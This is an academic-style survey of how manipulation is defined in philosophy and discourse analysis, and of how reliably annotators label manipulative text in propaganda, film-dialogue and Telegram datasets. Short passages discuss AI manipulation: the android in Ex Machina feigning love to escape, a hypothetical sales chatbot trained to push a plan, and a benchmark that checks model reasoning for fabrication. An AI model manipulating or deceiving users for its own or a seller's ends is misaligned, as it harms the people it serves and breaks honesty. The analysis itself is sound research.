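An opponent of the war could have used the same devices by saying, "I respect colleagues who disagree with me, but decent people will not let a reckless president send our brave troops to die for a lie." This sentence praises the speaker's side, condemns the other, and appeals to emotion and patriotism. Van Dijk could reply that an ordinary member of parliament lacks a prime minister's power and access to information. That reply is consistent, but an annotator would then have to find out who was speaking before choosing a label.

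### Vadai's checklist

Even if the speaker's position matters so much, an analyst can look for signs of manipulation in the words. Kata Vadai's *Critical Discourse Analysis for Language Education* (2017) presents a checklist for this, the Power, Ideology and Manipulation Identification instrument. It combines van Dijk's scheme with an earlier one that Chilton developed with Christina Schäffner. The analyst classifies each sentence or clause by what the speaker does with it, such as stating something or making a threat, and then examines the wording. The table lists the signs of manipulation.

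| What the analyst examines | Signs of manipulation |
|---|---|
| Statements | Lies, blurred information, a speaker who seems to know everything |
| Expressions of attitude | Appeals to emotional weak points, praise for "us" and blame for "them" |
| Promises and threats | False promises and groundless threats that play on hopes and fears |
| Word choice | Nouns, verbs and adjectives that make the two sides unequal |
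| Sentence structure | Active, passive and noun forms that claim credit or hide responsibility |

Vadai tried the checklist on one text, Blair's speech, which she chose because she already regarded it as a typical example of power, bias and manipulation. She classified 282 utterances from its 326 sentences, leaving out those that fitted no category. About 80% were statements and about 10% were requests or other attempts to get the audience to act. She judged that about 52% of the statements gave opinion rather than fact. She also found that Blair tended to use abstract, pleasant nouns such as "democracy" for his own side and concrete, frightening ones such as "anthrax" for Iraq.

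The figure of 52% is hard to interpret, because Vadai counts some factual claims as opinions. One example is Blair's statement that Saddam had planned to use his weapons against allied forces, which may be false or unproven but is a claim about what happened. She also gives an example of lying that may well be true. Blair said that Iraq's weapons ambitions turned out after the Gulf War to be "far more extensive than hitherto thought", and United Nations inspectors did discover undeclared weapons programmes after that war. Vadai allows that Blair may have been misinformed about the weapons he said Iraq still had.

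Her treatment of grammar has a more basic problem. The next table shows how she interprets the active and passive voice in the speech.

| | Active voice | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|
| Blair's side | Shows energy and ability: "I beg to move the motion" | Hides responsibility: "Military action was threatened" |
| Iraq's side | Stresses guilt: "Saddam had used the weapons against Iran" | Shows weakness: "Iraq was forced to admit" |

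All four combinations count as signs of manipulation, so an analyst who expects manipulation can find it in almost any sentence about either side. Some of the interpretations are also doubtful. Blair does not consistently hide who threatened Iraq, because later in the speech he says that "the US and the UK threatened military action".

Even the wording of the text can differ between versions. Van Dijk treats Blair's passionate belief as an emotional appeal, but the newspaper text that Vadai used has only "I believe we must hold firm," so an annotator working from it would find no expression of passion to label.

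Vadai gives no agreement coefficient, and the checklist has no rule for how many signs make a speech manipulative. She did not apply the checklist to a speech that people generally regard as honest, so her results cannot show whether it separates manipulation from ordinary political argument. She acknowledges that the analyst's views affect the results and calls for trials on more texts and other kinds of text.

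*Manipulation as an ideological tool in the political genre of Parliamentary discourses* faces a similar difficulty. It applies van Dijk's scheme to an August 2013 speech in which the Spanish prime minister, Mariano Rajoy, denied that his party had taken illegal cash donations. It finds that Rajoy presented his own side positively and his opponents negatively, and that this helped to make his denial manipulative. But an innocent prime minister would also have reason to defend his record and criticise his accusers. Whether the denial was honest depends on whether his party took the donations.

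### Manipulation between equals and from below

Vadai disagrees with van Dijk. In her comparison of power and manipulation, a manipulator does not need a high position and relies more on personal traits. Many familiar cases support her. Iago manipulates Othello, his own general. An employee may flatter a manager to get a promotion, and a teenager may nag a parent into buying a phone. Klenk observes that manipulation thrives in close relationships, even among people who would never coerce anyone.

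Joan, who gives extravagant gifts in Manne's *Non-Machiavellian Manipulation and the Opacity of Motive* (2014), is another example. She has no authority over her relatives, and if anyone in the family is in a weak position, she is.

Van Dijk accepts that children can manipulate their parents and students their teachers, but he leaves these cases out of his account because they work as a form of opposition or through personal characteristics, not through a position of power. That limit is reasonable for a study of politics, but if these cases are manipulation, a general definition cannot require dominance. An annotator who followed van Dijk strictly would have to leave Iago's lies to Othello, his superior, unmarked.

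A defender could try to keep the condition by defining power more broadly, but the condition would then exclude hardly anything. Iago would have power because he knows what Othello does not, Joan because she can make her relatives feel guilty, and the teenager because he can spoil his parent's evening. But so would anyone who succeeds in influencing someone, including a friend who gives good advice.

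Power can still matter even if manipulation doesn't require it. "I'd be so disappointed if you couldn't make it on Saturday" is easy to refuse when it comes from a friend with a spare cinema ticket, but may be hard to refuse when it comes from an employer who decides next month's shifts. Since the words alone would not reveal the relationship, a codebook could ask annotators to record it separately, and researchers could then see whether it affected the labels.

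### What a role allows

A person's social role doesn't always match their power. A doctor may be less powerful than a rich and famous patient, but she still owes him honest advice. In role-based accounts, whether an act counts as manipulation depends on what people in a given role are allowed to do.

Van Dijk's discussion of newspapers comes close to an account of this kind. He says a newspaper may support a candidate during an election campaign as long as it uses facts and arguments. If it lies, distorts the facts or omits very important information to influence the vote, it manipulates its readers, assuming readers have a right to proper information about the candidates. By "proper" he means balanced, relevant and fairly complete. These standards also appear in journalists' codes of ethics, which don't bind a man who tells his neighbour only the good things about a candidate.

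*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) gives rights a more central place. It defines behaviour as manipulated when an injustice, meaning the violation of a right or entitlement, explains it in the relevant way. Iago violates Othello's entitlement to the truth, and this explains why Othello kills Desdemona. If a bad dream had convinced Othello that Desdemona was unfaithful, his act would have been tragic but not manipulated. If she really had been unfaithful, he could still have complained about how Iago brought about his belief.

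Klenk's definition concerns rights in general, but many rights come with roles. Suppose people in different roles say, "Most people in your position choose this one." For each speaker, the table gives what the listener could reasonably expect and a fact that would make the advice suspect.

| Speaker and subject | What the listener can expect | What would break the expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor, about a drug | Advice based on the patient's health, with the alternatives explained | The manufacturer pays the doctor for each prescription |
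| Salesperson, about a phone | True statements, and an interest in making the sale | Most customers choose a different phone |
| Teacher, about an optional course | Advice based on what suits the pupil | The teacher only wants to stop the course from closing |
| Friend, about a hotel | A sincere opinion | The friend secretly earns a commission |

A commission matters in the friend's case but not in the salesperson's, because customers know that salespeople profit from what they sell. A definition based only on hidden motives might miss this difference. Roles also help labellers, because many professions have written rules, which are easier to check than a speaker's intentions.

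Written rules are less helpful when they use the word that the annotator is trying to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that medical ethicists widely believe manipulation invalidates a patient's consent, but agree far less on which influences are manipulative. A code that simply forbids doctors from manipulating patients does not settle whether a doctor may quote a survival rate to encourage someone to have an operation.

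Breaking the rules of a role is also not enough for manipulation. A doctor who gossips about a patient in a lift violates the patient's rights but does not manipulate him. Klenk's account avoids this result because it requires the injustice to explain the target's behaviour. But a robbery is an injustice that explains why the victim hands over his wallet, and robbery is coercion, not manipulation. Klenk's account therefore depends on what it means for an injustice to explain behaviour "in the relevant way". A role-based account needs a similar restriction, such as a requirement that the speaker also uses trickery or pressure.

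A person can also keep to the rules and still manipulate someone. The interrogator who plays on Tonya's guilt to find a bomb may be doing what his job allows, but most people would still say that he manipulates her. Klenk considers cases that seem to involve no injustice, such as sulking to get a partner's attention and manipulating a volunteer who has consented to it in an experiment. He replies that an injustice can be very small. This is plausible for sulking, but it is hard to see what right the experimenter violates if the volunteer knew what she was agreeing to.

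Roles can also have bad customs. Suppose every car dealer in a town invents a rival buyer to hurry the customer. If custom decides what dealers may do, the trick stops being manipulation once enough of them use it. The label could instead depend on what a role ought to allow, which is a better standard, but annotators would then have to decide how much honesty a seller owes a buyer. That is a question about fair trade, not about the message. Some people also have two roles at once, like a friend who sells insurance, and the listener may not know which role the person is speaking in.

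These accounts therefore all rely on views about rights, fairness or people's interests. Van Dijk is open about this. He calls manipulation an observer's category, which critical analysts apply but few speakers would apply to themselves, and he treats the ethics of discourse as part of the foundations of his field. He could add that every legal system judges abuses of power, and that some cases are not very controversial. For example, few people would defend a government that knowingly blamed the wrong group for a bombing.

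A codebook can reduce the problem by stating its assumptions. It could tell annotators to assume that voters have a right to know about a candidate's criminal convictions, and to mark any campaign profile that omits them. Annotators who reject the assumption could still apply the rule, and readers of the results would know what the label meant. The rule would not show that the assumption was correct, however, and doctors, teachers and friends would need separate rules.

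### The position of an AI system

Klenk uses his definition to explain how technology could manipulate people even if it has no intentions. He begins with the film *Ex Machina* (2014), in which an android, Ava, pretends to love an engineer, Caleb, so that he will help her escape, and then leaves him to die. Existing systems are much less capable than Ava, but Klenk points out that they can reliably predict people's psychology, have powerful ways of influencing them, and have "aims" that may conflict with theirs. A recommender, for instance, can choose one video out of billions to show a user.

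The recommender system seems to have power in van Dijk's sense, because it controls what the user sees and the user knows little about how it works. But van Dijk attributes dominance to social groups and institutions, so on his account the company that runs the system could abuse its power over users through the software. To apply the label, an annotator would need to know whose interests the recommendations serve, and a list of the videos isn't enough to determine that.

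Klenk's definition does not require anyone to abuse power on purpose, so it may apply to much simpler technology. He discusses the philosopher Langdon Winner's description of underpasses so low that they kept certain groups from reaching desirable recreation areas, and asks whether the people who stayed away were manipulated. If they were, the definition goes well beyond influence on beliefs and feelings, and comes closer to the situational manipulation of the man on the water tower. It would also be of little use for labelling text, because it would cover cases that involve no text.

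Roles are easier to apply when a system takes over a job with known duties. Klenk mentions proposals for social robots to take on important roles in education, and conversational AI that is increasingly a customer's first contact with a manufacturer. If a robot tutor has a teacher's duties, it should encourage pupils in ways that help them learn. An annotator could then ask whether a good teacher might write a message such as "I'll be sad if you stop now". But someone must first decide that the duties carry over, and a recommender could fit more than one role. Its users may have a right to balanced information about election candidates if it is like a newspaper editor, but probably not if it is like a shopkeeper choosing what to put in the window.

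## Do the accounts give the same label to the same message?

A doctor, a salesperson, a teacher and a friend can all tell someone what most people in their position choose, and a role-based account judges each of them by different facts. The other accounts also depend on facts outside the sentence, though not always the same ones. An invented message makes the comparison easier:

"Most people in your position choose plan B, and the offer ends tonight."

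Suppose this message reaches its readers in five situations. The words are the same each time.

- Honest adviser: Nadia is choosing an insurance plan. Both claims are true, and the adviser earns nothing from her choice.
- False deadline: the sender knows that the offer will still be open tomorrow.
- Hidden commission: both claims are true, but the adviser earns a commission on plan B and keeps this from Nadia.
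- Benefits office: an office that has overpaid some claimants offers them plans for paying the money back. Both claims are true, and the claimants cannot go to another office.
- Sales chatbot: an insurer has trained a chatbot to raise sales, and the chatbot produces the message. Both claims are true.

In the table, "yes" means the message is manipulation under that account. "Open" means the answer depends on a fact missing from the story or on a point the account leaves unsettled. The trickery row uses the sender's own standard, as Noggle did in 1996. The row on heuristics, or mental shortcuts, uses the narrower version of that account, in which the shortcut must mislead the person who relies on it.

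| Account | Honest adviser | False deadline | Hidden commission | Benefits office | Sales chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trickery | No: true and relevant | Yes: creates a false belief | Yes: Nadia thinks the advice is disinterested | No: true and relevant | Open: does a chatbot have standards of its own? |
| Pressure | No: only reports a deadline | Yes: makes waiting seem costly | No: the commission adds no pressure | Open: what happens to those who refuse? | Open: did the insurer set the deadline to hurry buyers? |
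| Hidden influence | No: conceals nothing | Yes: conceals that the offer continues | Open: is a hidden motive enough? | No: the office's power is obvious | Open: do buyers know its purpose? |
| Carelessness | Open: why these words? | Yes: a false deadline reveals no reason | Open: chosen for Nadia or for the commission? | Open: to inform people or to close cases? | Yes: training rewarded sales |
| Exploited heuristics | No: the majority is a fair guide | Yes: hurrying is a mistake | Yes: trust in the adviser misleads | Open: did the others choose freely? | Open: did the chatbot create the majority? |
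| Dominance | No: nobody abuses power | Open: is the sender powerful? | Open: is the adviser's firm powerful? | Open: does plan B harm claimants? | Open: does plan B harm buyers? |
| Role | No: does an adviser's job | Yes: even sellers owe the truth | Yes: an adviser should disclose it | Open: may an office hurry claimants? | Open: adviser or salesperson? |

### Where the accounts split

The accounts come closest to agreeing about the honest adviser and the false deadline. They could still disagree about the honest adviser if the adviser was careless. The adviser earns nothing, which removes one bad motive, but might use this sentence with every caller because it ends calls quickly. On Klenk's account, that would be manipulation, even though Nadia has learned two true and useful things.

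Van Dijk's dominance account is the exception for the false deadline, because it covers only powerful speakers. Under this account, an invented deadline could count as manipulation if it came from a large bank, but not if it came from a man selling his old car.

The accounts would also disagree about the false deadline if Nadia saw through it because she had noticed that this firm's offers end "tonight" every night. The influence would no longer be hidden from her, but she might still have a complaint. Greenspan describes an administrator who seeks a colleague's agreement by raising serious matters just before a class, while showing agitation that tends to be contagious. The colleague catches on and learns to put off answering. Greenspan thinks the administrator has violated the colleague's autonomy anyway, because the agitation still intrudes on the decision. If the deadline flusters Nadia,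 Greenspan's argument applies to her too.

For the hidden commission, the pressure account clearly gives "no", while the trickery, heuristics and role accounts all give "yes". The hidden-influence account's answer depends on what has to be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Radim Belohrad, who thinks manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. His version probably covers an adviser who poses as disinterested. Alan Strudler requires an influence that works only because the person is unaware of it, so the label would depend on whether Nadia would have chosen plan B even if she had known about the commission. The encyclopedia also quotes Susser and colleagues' condition that the target could not easily become aware of the influence, which may not hold if the firm lists its commissions on its website.

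Under the heuristics account, the label is "yes" because Maillat describes manipulation as an attempt to stop hearers from reaching assumptions that clash with the message. Nadia may have no way to learn about this commission, but she knows that advisers often earn commissions, and talk about what other customers do gives her something else to think about.

The benefits office deceives nobody and hides nothing, so any case for calling its message manipulative rests on its position. The encyclopedia notes that, on the pressure model, financial desperation may make people especially vulnerable to threats to worsen their situation. How much pressure the claimants are under depends on what happens if they don't choose plan B. If the office will otherwise take back the whole sum next month, the message may be closer to coercion. If they only lose a small discount, it may hardly be pressure.

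Greenspan's own view is that manipulation, where it is objectionable, sets up unfair terms of social exchange, something like price-fixing. The manipulator takes more than a fair share of power over another person's choice. This description seems to fit the office, but she also says that someone can restrict a choice openly without manipulating anyone. Whether the restriction is fair depends on the options and on the authority of the person who sets them. On this view, the office may be treating claimants unfairly without manipulating them.

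*The Hidden Puppet Master* separates those questions in another way. In its taxonomy, an otherwise acceptable nudge can become impermissible if the user is vulnerable, there is an imbalance of power, or the decision is hard to reverse. These factors affect only the moral assessment, so an annotator could describe the influence in the same way for the honest adviser and the benefits office, and still judge the office more harshly.

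The accounts disagree most sharply about the sales chatbot, because it gives Nadia exactly the same message as the honest adviser. The carelessness account distinguishes the two by how the message was produced, since the chatbot's training favoured whatever sold more plans. But if Nadia is equally well informed in both cases, one could fairly ask what she has to complain about. A defender of the account could answer that she was lucky, because the chatbot would have said something less helpful if that had sold better.

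On the trickery account, the label depends on what one thinks about machines and intention. The encyclopedia lists several positions one could take. One could deny that manipulation requires intention, or hold that it does and conclude that the chatbot manipulates nobody. A middle position is that the chatbot's influence is "manipulation-like", a phrase from Sven Nyholm. One could also blame designers who took too little care to prevent such influence. Annotators with different views would label the chatbot's message differently even if they had its full training records.

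If the chatbot tells thousands of customers that most people choose plan B, and many of them follow the crowd, the claim may also be true mainly because the chatbot keeps repeating it. Plan B's popularity would then be poor evidence that the plan is good.

### The limit on labelling from words alone

*Alignment of Language Agents*, where Kenton and colleagues proposed their early definition, acknowledges that judging an example sometimes requires wider context. As the plan B message shows, if the same words deserve different labels in different situations, nobody who sees only the words can label them correctly every time.

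An example shows how often such a labeller can be right. Suppose a codebook requires annotators to mark messages with a false deadline, and they receive 100 copies of the plan B message, 30 of which have a false deadline. An annotator who marks none of them labels 70 correctly, and one who marks all of them labels 30 correctly. An annotator who gives each copy a 30% chance of a mark has an expected accuracy of 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%, which is still below the 70% from marking none.

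The general rule follows from the same calculation. Let p be the share of copies that deserve the label, and q the probability that the annotator marks any given copy:

expected accuracy = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1)

If p is less than a half, accuracy falls as q rises, so the best policy is to mark nothing. If p is more than a half, the best policy is to mark everything. Expected accuracy therefore cannot exceed the larger of p and 1 − p. This limit is lowest, at 50%, when half of the copies deserve the label.

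More skill would not raise this cap, because an experienced linguist, a larger language model and a vote among fifty annotators would all be looking at the same sentence. Agreement would not reveal the problem either, since annotators who marked nothing would agree about all 100 copies. Their accuracy would be 70% even though they had found none of the false deadlines, which is a recall of zero.

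The cap also depends on which account is used to decide the correct labels. Suppose 20 of the 70 copies with a true deadline come from advisers who hide a commission. On the role account, 50 of the 100 copies should then get the label, and the cap drops to 50%. On the pressure account, the cap stays at 70%, because hiding a commission adds no pressure.

False deadlines are common enough for this to matter. Arunesh Mathur and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, searched about 11,000 shopping websites for dark patterns, which are designs that steer users towards choices they might not otherwise make. They found 393 countdown timers and identified 157 as deceptive by revisiting the sites every four hours for five days. If the deceptive timers had looked exactly like the others, the best that someone who saw each timer only once could have done was to call them all honest and be right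 about 60% of the time.

### What raises the limit

Facts about the offer are often enough to show that a deadline is false. In October 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority fined the retailer Wayfair £4.8 million over one-day deals that it advertised with countdown timers and the words "Here Today, Gone Tomorrow". Many of the products were still available at the same price or less after the deadline. An honest shop could have used the same slogan, so someone has to check the price again the next day to tell the two apart.

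Claims about popularity take more work to check. According to Mondaq's *UK Consumer Law Revolution*, the mattress company Emma Sleep told shoppers in February 2022 that one mattress was in "High Demand!" because people had viewed it 6,458 times in 24 hours. The company sold seven that day, and stock was normal. Checking the number of views alone would not have shown whether demand was high. To check "Most people in your position", a fact-checker would similarly need the sales records, and would also have to decide which customers count as being in Nadia's position.

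The honest adviser and the one with the hidden commission both make true claims about the offer, so telling them apart takes evidence of their goals, such as a record of who pays them. With a language model, the evidence may include the reasoning it writes before it replies. *CogManip*, a 2026 test of manipulative behaviour in long conversations with language models, uses such reasoning in some of its labelling rules. For "fabrication", for instance, annotators look for a reply that gives specific false data when the reasoning contains no solid evidence for it. A developer can usually check both, but a customer who sees only the reply cannot. The method also depends on the written reasoning reflecting how the model arrived at its answer.

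The benefits office and an adviser whom Nadia can ignore have different relationships with the recipient. Maillat and Oswald observe that discourse analysts usually examine the broad social setting before they call a discourse manipulative. An annotator could learn part of that setting from a letterhead, but not whether claimants have an alternative to the office.

Conversation history can change the label even when the sender, the facts and the relationship stay the same. If Nadia has just asked what most people choose and how long she has to decide, the plan B message answers her questions. If she has already said twice that she wants to think it over, it looks more like nagging. History can also show that a deadline is false, for example when the sender also said the night before that the offer ends "tonight".

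### When wording and context go together

Real messages are rarely identical, and dishonest senders may write differently from honest ones. Suppose the 100 messages come in two versions. Forty read "Hurry, the offer ends tonight!" and 24 of those deadlines are false. The other 60 read "The offer closes at midnight" and only 6 of those are false. There are still 30 false deadlines, but an annotator can now mark only the messages that begin with "Hurry". This gives 24 correct labels in the first group and 54 in the second, so accuracy rises from 70% to 78%.

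Programs that detect dark patterns can learn such cues. *Why is the User Interface a Dark Pattern?* (2024) found that words such as "limited", "expire" and "hurry" affected the predictions of a language model trained for this task. These words may be useful evidence, but a shop whose sale really does end tonight may use them too. In the invented example, the annotator wrongly marks 16 honest messages and misses 6 false deadlines.

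A cue that works in one collection may also fail in another. If sellers learn that a program looks for "hurry", they can write "closes at midnight" and keep the false deadline. Some deceptive offers cannot be recognised from one customer's screen, whatever the wording. The same paper describes shops that call an offer "exclusive to specific users" but show it to everyone.

### Who could hold the evidence

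The next table lists what each account requires and who might know it. A reader has only the message. A fact-checker can also consult outside sources, a developer can inspect how a system was trained and what it recorded, and the target knows what they noticed and how they decided. If a person wrote the message, their employer may hold some of the records that a developer would hold for a chatbot.

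| Account | Evidence needed | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Trickery | Whether the claims are true, and whether the sender thought the target's response was appropriate | Fact-checker for the claims; developer for any record of a chatbot's aims |
| Pressure | What refusing costs, and whether the target could reasonably refuse | Reader, if the message states the cost; fact-checker for the alternatives; target for how hard it was to refuse |
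| Hidden influence | What the sender concealed, and what the target noticed | Developer for a chatbot's purpose; target for what they noticed |
| Carelessness | Why the sender chose this message over others | Developer, from the training goal and the alternatives tested |
| Exploited heuristics | Which shortcut the target used, and whether it misled them | Reader for the device in the text; fact-checker for its reliability; target for whether they relied on it |
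| Dominance | The sender's power, and whether the result harms the recipients' group | Fact-checker for both; target for their own losses |
| Role | The sender's role, its duties and any breach of them | Fact-checker, from professional rules and payment records; target for the role they thought the sender had |

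## How well do people agree when they label manipulative text?

In most datasets of manipulative text, annotators see only the passage and perhaps the text around it, as a reader would. Researchers have built such datasets from news articles, film scripts, social media posts and courtroom dialogues. Many of the codebooks borrow from earlier work on propaganda.

### Propaganda techniques in the news

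Early programs for detecting propaganda learned from articles labelled according to the news outlet that published them. These labels were often wrong, because a propagandistic site may publish neutral reports to seem credible. Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, instead had annotators mark the exact passages that use any of 18 techniques. These include loaded language, name calling, appeals to fear, the bandwagon ("everyone else is doing it") and the straw man (refuting a distorted version of an opponent's claim).

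The team collected 451 articles from 48 outlets. In a first trial, members of the public rarely saw propaganda in texts that matched their own beliefs, so the team hired six professional annotators. Four of them worked in pairs. Both members of a pair marked the same articles independently, then met with one of the other two annotators to agree on a final version. The work took 395 hours.

Da San Martino and colleagues measured agreement with gamma, a coefficient for tasks in which annotators mark where a passage begins and ends and also choose its label. Before any discussion, the two pairs of annotators had gammas of 0.30 and 0.34 on which passages to mark, and 0.24 and 0.28 when the technique also had to match. Gamma is a strict measure, but these values are low for professionals who had definitions and a flowchart to work from.

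Agreement fell only slightly when the technique also had to match, so annotators seldom gave different names to the same passage. More often, one annotator in a pair marked a passage that the other didn't. The pairs discussed 11,122 of these marks, keeping 53% and rejecting 47%. Annotators therefore marked too much almost as often as too little, although Da San Martino and colleagues conclude that disagreement came mainly from missed instances. The table shows how much the four annotators differed.

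| Annotator | Solitary marks that survived discussion | Agreement with the final version (gamma) |
|---|---|---|
| A (first pair) | 70% | 0.54 |
| B (first pair) | 48% | 0.72 |
| C (second pair) | 57% | 0.74 |
| D (second pair) | 31% | 0.39 |

Annotator A was probably cautious, since the final version kept most of the marks that only A had made but also contained much that A had not marked. Annotator D may have been careless, or may have had a broader idea of propaganda than the others.

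The best program in 2019 had an F1 of 0.39 for finding the passages and 0.23 for also naming the technique. F1 combines precision and recall into one score from 0 to 1. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition based on the same corpus, which the organisers expanded to 536 articles. They also reduced the list to 14 techniques by merging or dropping rare ones. The best F1 was 0.52 for finding passages and 0.62 for naming the technique in a passage the organisers had already marked. The winner of the naming task scored 0.77 on loaded language but only 0.08 on a rare class that combined bandwagon appeals with comparisons to hated groups.

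In the 2020 corpus, agreement between each annotator and the final labels averaged about 0.6. This is much higher than the first figures from 2019, but the annotators had helped to negotiate the final labels. Such scores vary widely even within one project. In *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Memes* (2021), alpha between each of three annotators and the final labels ranged from 0.56 to 0.91. *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Code-Switched Social Media Text* (2023), which covers posts that mix languages, compares two annotators directly and reports an alpha of 0.76.

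The lists have since grown and spread to more languages. *SemEval-2023 Task 3* (Piskorski, 2023), a later competition, used 23 techniques and labelled whole paragraphs instead of exact passages. There is little sign that agreement has improved. For *ProBel* (2026), a collection in Arabic and English with 23 techniques, gamma between individual annotators and the final labels was 0.55 and 0.54, slightly below the 2020 figure.

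### Manipulation in film dialogue

*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) labels conversations instead of news. It defines mental manipulation as using language to change or control someone's state of mind for the manipulator's benefit. The dataset has 4,000 two-character dialogues from film scripts. Since most conversations contain no manipulation, the researchers selected likely ones by searching for 175 phrases and by training a program to find more.

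Seventeen college students attended tutorials, and three of them read each dialogue. They first decided whether it contained manipulation. If it did, they could choose up to three of 11 techniques, such as intimidation or playing the victim, and say whether anyone was a victim. If they saw a victim, they could choose up to two of five vulnerabilities:

- naivety
- dependency on the manipulator
- low self-esteem
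- an excessive sense of responsibility
- a habit of explaining away hurtful behaviour.

Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.596 for whether a dialogue was manipulative. All three students agreed on 2,915 dialogues and split two to one on the other 1,085. They agreed much less about vulnerabilities. Of the 2,016 dialogues that all three called manipulative, at least two students chose the same technique for 87%, but the same vulnerability for only 30%. Some students may have seen no victim, and they could also answer "cannot decide". It is also hard to tell from six or seven lines of dialogue whether a character is naive or merely polite.

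Some of the definitions are very broad. "Persuasion or seduction" includes using logical reasoning to make others lower their defences, which could describe a good argument. "Feigning innocence" means implying that any harm was accidental, as an honest apology also does. These definitions begin with the words "The manipulator", so they mainly help annotators who have already decided that the speaker is manipulative.

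In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on the dialogues with unanimous labels. Without examples to follow, it was right about 66% of the time, slightly less often than a program that called every dialogue manipulative (68%). It wrongly flagged 312 of the 899 dialogues that all three students had labelled not manipulative. The best model, a version of Llama 2 trained on the dataset, was right 77% of the time. These models are now several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

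Newer datasets use speech that is less scripted. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) introduces MultiManip, a set of group conversations from reality shows labelled with techniques adapted from Barnhill's work. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) presents ReaMent, 5,000 dialogues from web videos, with the interruptions and unfinished sentences that film scripts often lack. In *CLAIM* (2025), four researchers labelled courtroom dialogues for the presence of manipulation, the main manipulator and 11 techniques.

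More natural speech does not make the labels more reliable. The four researchers in the courtroom project used language models to help them annotate, so they may sometimes have agreed because they followed the same model. They also tried to keep only items on which a majority agreed, while the ReaMent team removed low-quality labels. Such filtering removes careless work, but it can also remove cases on which careful people disagree.

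### Telegram posts in wartime

*The UNLP 2025 Shared Task on Detecting Social Media Manipulation* (Kyslyi, Romanyshyn and Sydorskyi, 2025) describes a competition that used 9,557 posts in Ukrainian and Russian from Ukrainian news and political channels on Telegram, a messaging app. Media experts labelled each post with any of ten manipulation techniques it used and marked the manipulative passages. Loaded language appeared in 4,932 posts and the straw man in only 345.

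The media organisation Texty.org.ua, which compiled the list of techniques, held a focus group where journalists, editors and media analysts discussed which rhetorical patterns count as manipulation and which manipulations might be acceptable during the active phase of the war. If the codebook excludes acceptable cases, a count of manipulative posts depends partly on a moral judgement.

The experts marked 76% of the Russian-language posts as manipulative, compared with 62% of the Ukrainian-language ones. Channels that post in Russian may use these techniques more, or the experts may have been more suspicious of those channels.

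The winning team used Gemma 2, a large language model from Google, and had an F1 of 0.64 for finding manipulative passages. It scored 0.49 for naming techniques, averaged over the ten techniques so that rare ones counted as much as common ones. But larger models don't always do better. In *Comparing Methods for Multi-Label Classification of Manipulation Techniques in Ukrainian Telegram Content*, Melnychuk (2025) found that XLM-R, an older and smaller model, outperformed a tuned large language model, which scored 0.28 to 0.33.

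The best score for finding passages is higher than the 0.52 from 2020, but the posts, languages and scoring rules were different. Kyslyi and colleagues do not report how many experts read each post or how well they agreed, so some of the winner's errors could be due to inconsistent labels.

### What the codebooks assume

The labels in these codebooks fit some of the philosophical accounts better than others, although none of the codebooks was written to choose between accounts. The table gives the closest account for three of the schemes.

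| Scheme | What annotators label | Closest account | What the labels leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Da San Martino and colleagues, news | Techniques in marked passages | Exploited heuristics | The writer's purpose, and whether the claims are true |
| Wang and colleagues, film dialogue | Manipulation, techniques and vulnerabilities | Exploitation of personal weaknesses, as in Barnhill | The speakers' relationship, and who has power over whom |
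| Kyslyi and colleagues, Telegram | Techniques in posts | Exploited heuristics | Who runs the channel, and for what purpose |

Several propaganda techniques, including repetition, the bandwagon and the appeal to authority, rely on mental shortcuts. Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) quote a definition of propaganda that requires it to be deliberately designed to influence people. But the annotators marked techniques, so they did not have to decide whether a text was deliberately designed that way.

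The news codebook also leaves out techniques that annotators need outside facts to identify, such as card stacking, which means presenting only the facts that favour one side. The Telegram list includes a very similar technique, cherry picking, which the experts found in 1,280 posts. Annotators can apply that label reliably only if they know what the post omitted.

Wang and colleagues replaced the characters' names with "Person1" and "Person2" to reduce bias. This may prevent some prejudice, but it can also hide that one speaker is the other's mother or employer. The courtroom scheme records who the main manipulator is, but a role-based account would need to record what a lawyer may properly do to a witness.

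### What people call manipulation without a codebook

The 175 phrases in the film project give some idea of the popular concept of manipulation. They include "how could you do this to me", "you are too sensitive" and "it was not intentional". Wang and colleagues collected them from advice websites that they found by searching for phrases manipulative people use. The sites overlapped a good deal and seem mainly concerned with guilt, blame and denial in close relationships, which is a much narrower idea than the philosophers'. People also say many of the phrases honestly.

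In *Exposing propaganda* (2024), six annotators labelled press articles. Their use of "Propaganda" correlated most strongly with "Fake News", "Pejorative" and "Exaggeration". Agreement was scored from 0, when the annotators split three to three, to 1, when all six agreed. The average for every label was above 0.4, which the paper describes as moderate to high. But if the scale is linear, an average of 0.4 is only slightly better than a four-to-two split, which would score 0.33.

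### Why annotators disagree

Rare categories are hard to label consistently. In the 2019 news corpus, annotators found only 15 straw men in 21,230 sentences. An annotator looking for 18 techniques at once can easily miss one that turns up every thirty articles, and a single miss changes the agreement on that technique a lot.

Kappa is also lower when manipulation is rarer, even if the annotators are just as accurate. Suppose two annotators each judge 90% of dialogues correctly and make their mistakes independently. If 70% of the dialogues are manipulative, as in the film dataset, kappa is about 0.60. If only 5% are, which might be closer to the rate in ordinary conversation, kappa is about 0.25. The film dataset's kappa of 0.596 therefore depends partly on how Wang and colleagues selected the dialogues.

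Passages and categories have unclear boundaries. One annotator may mark an insulting word and another the whole clause. The 2019 codebook gives "Republican congressweasels" as an example of name calling, but the phrase could also be loaded language. Some codebooks make this worse by allowing only one label. In *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (2025), three annotators had to choose the single most significant technique in each tweet, although many tweets used different techniques in different parts. Agreement on broad categories was moderate, but annotators chose the specific techniques inconsistently.

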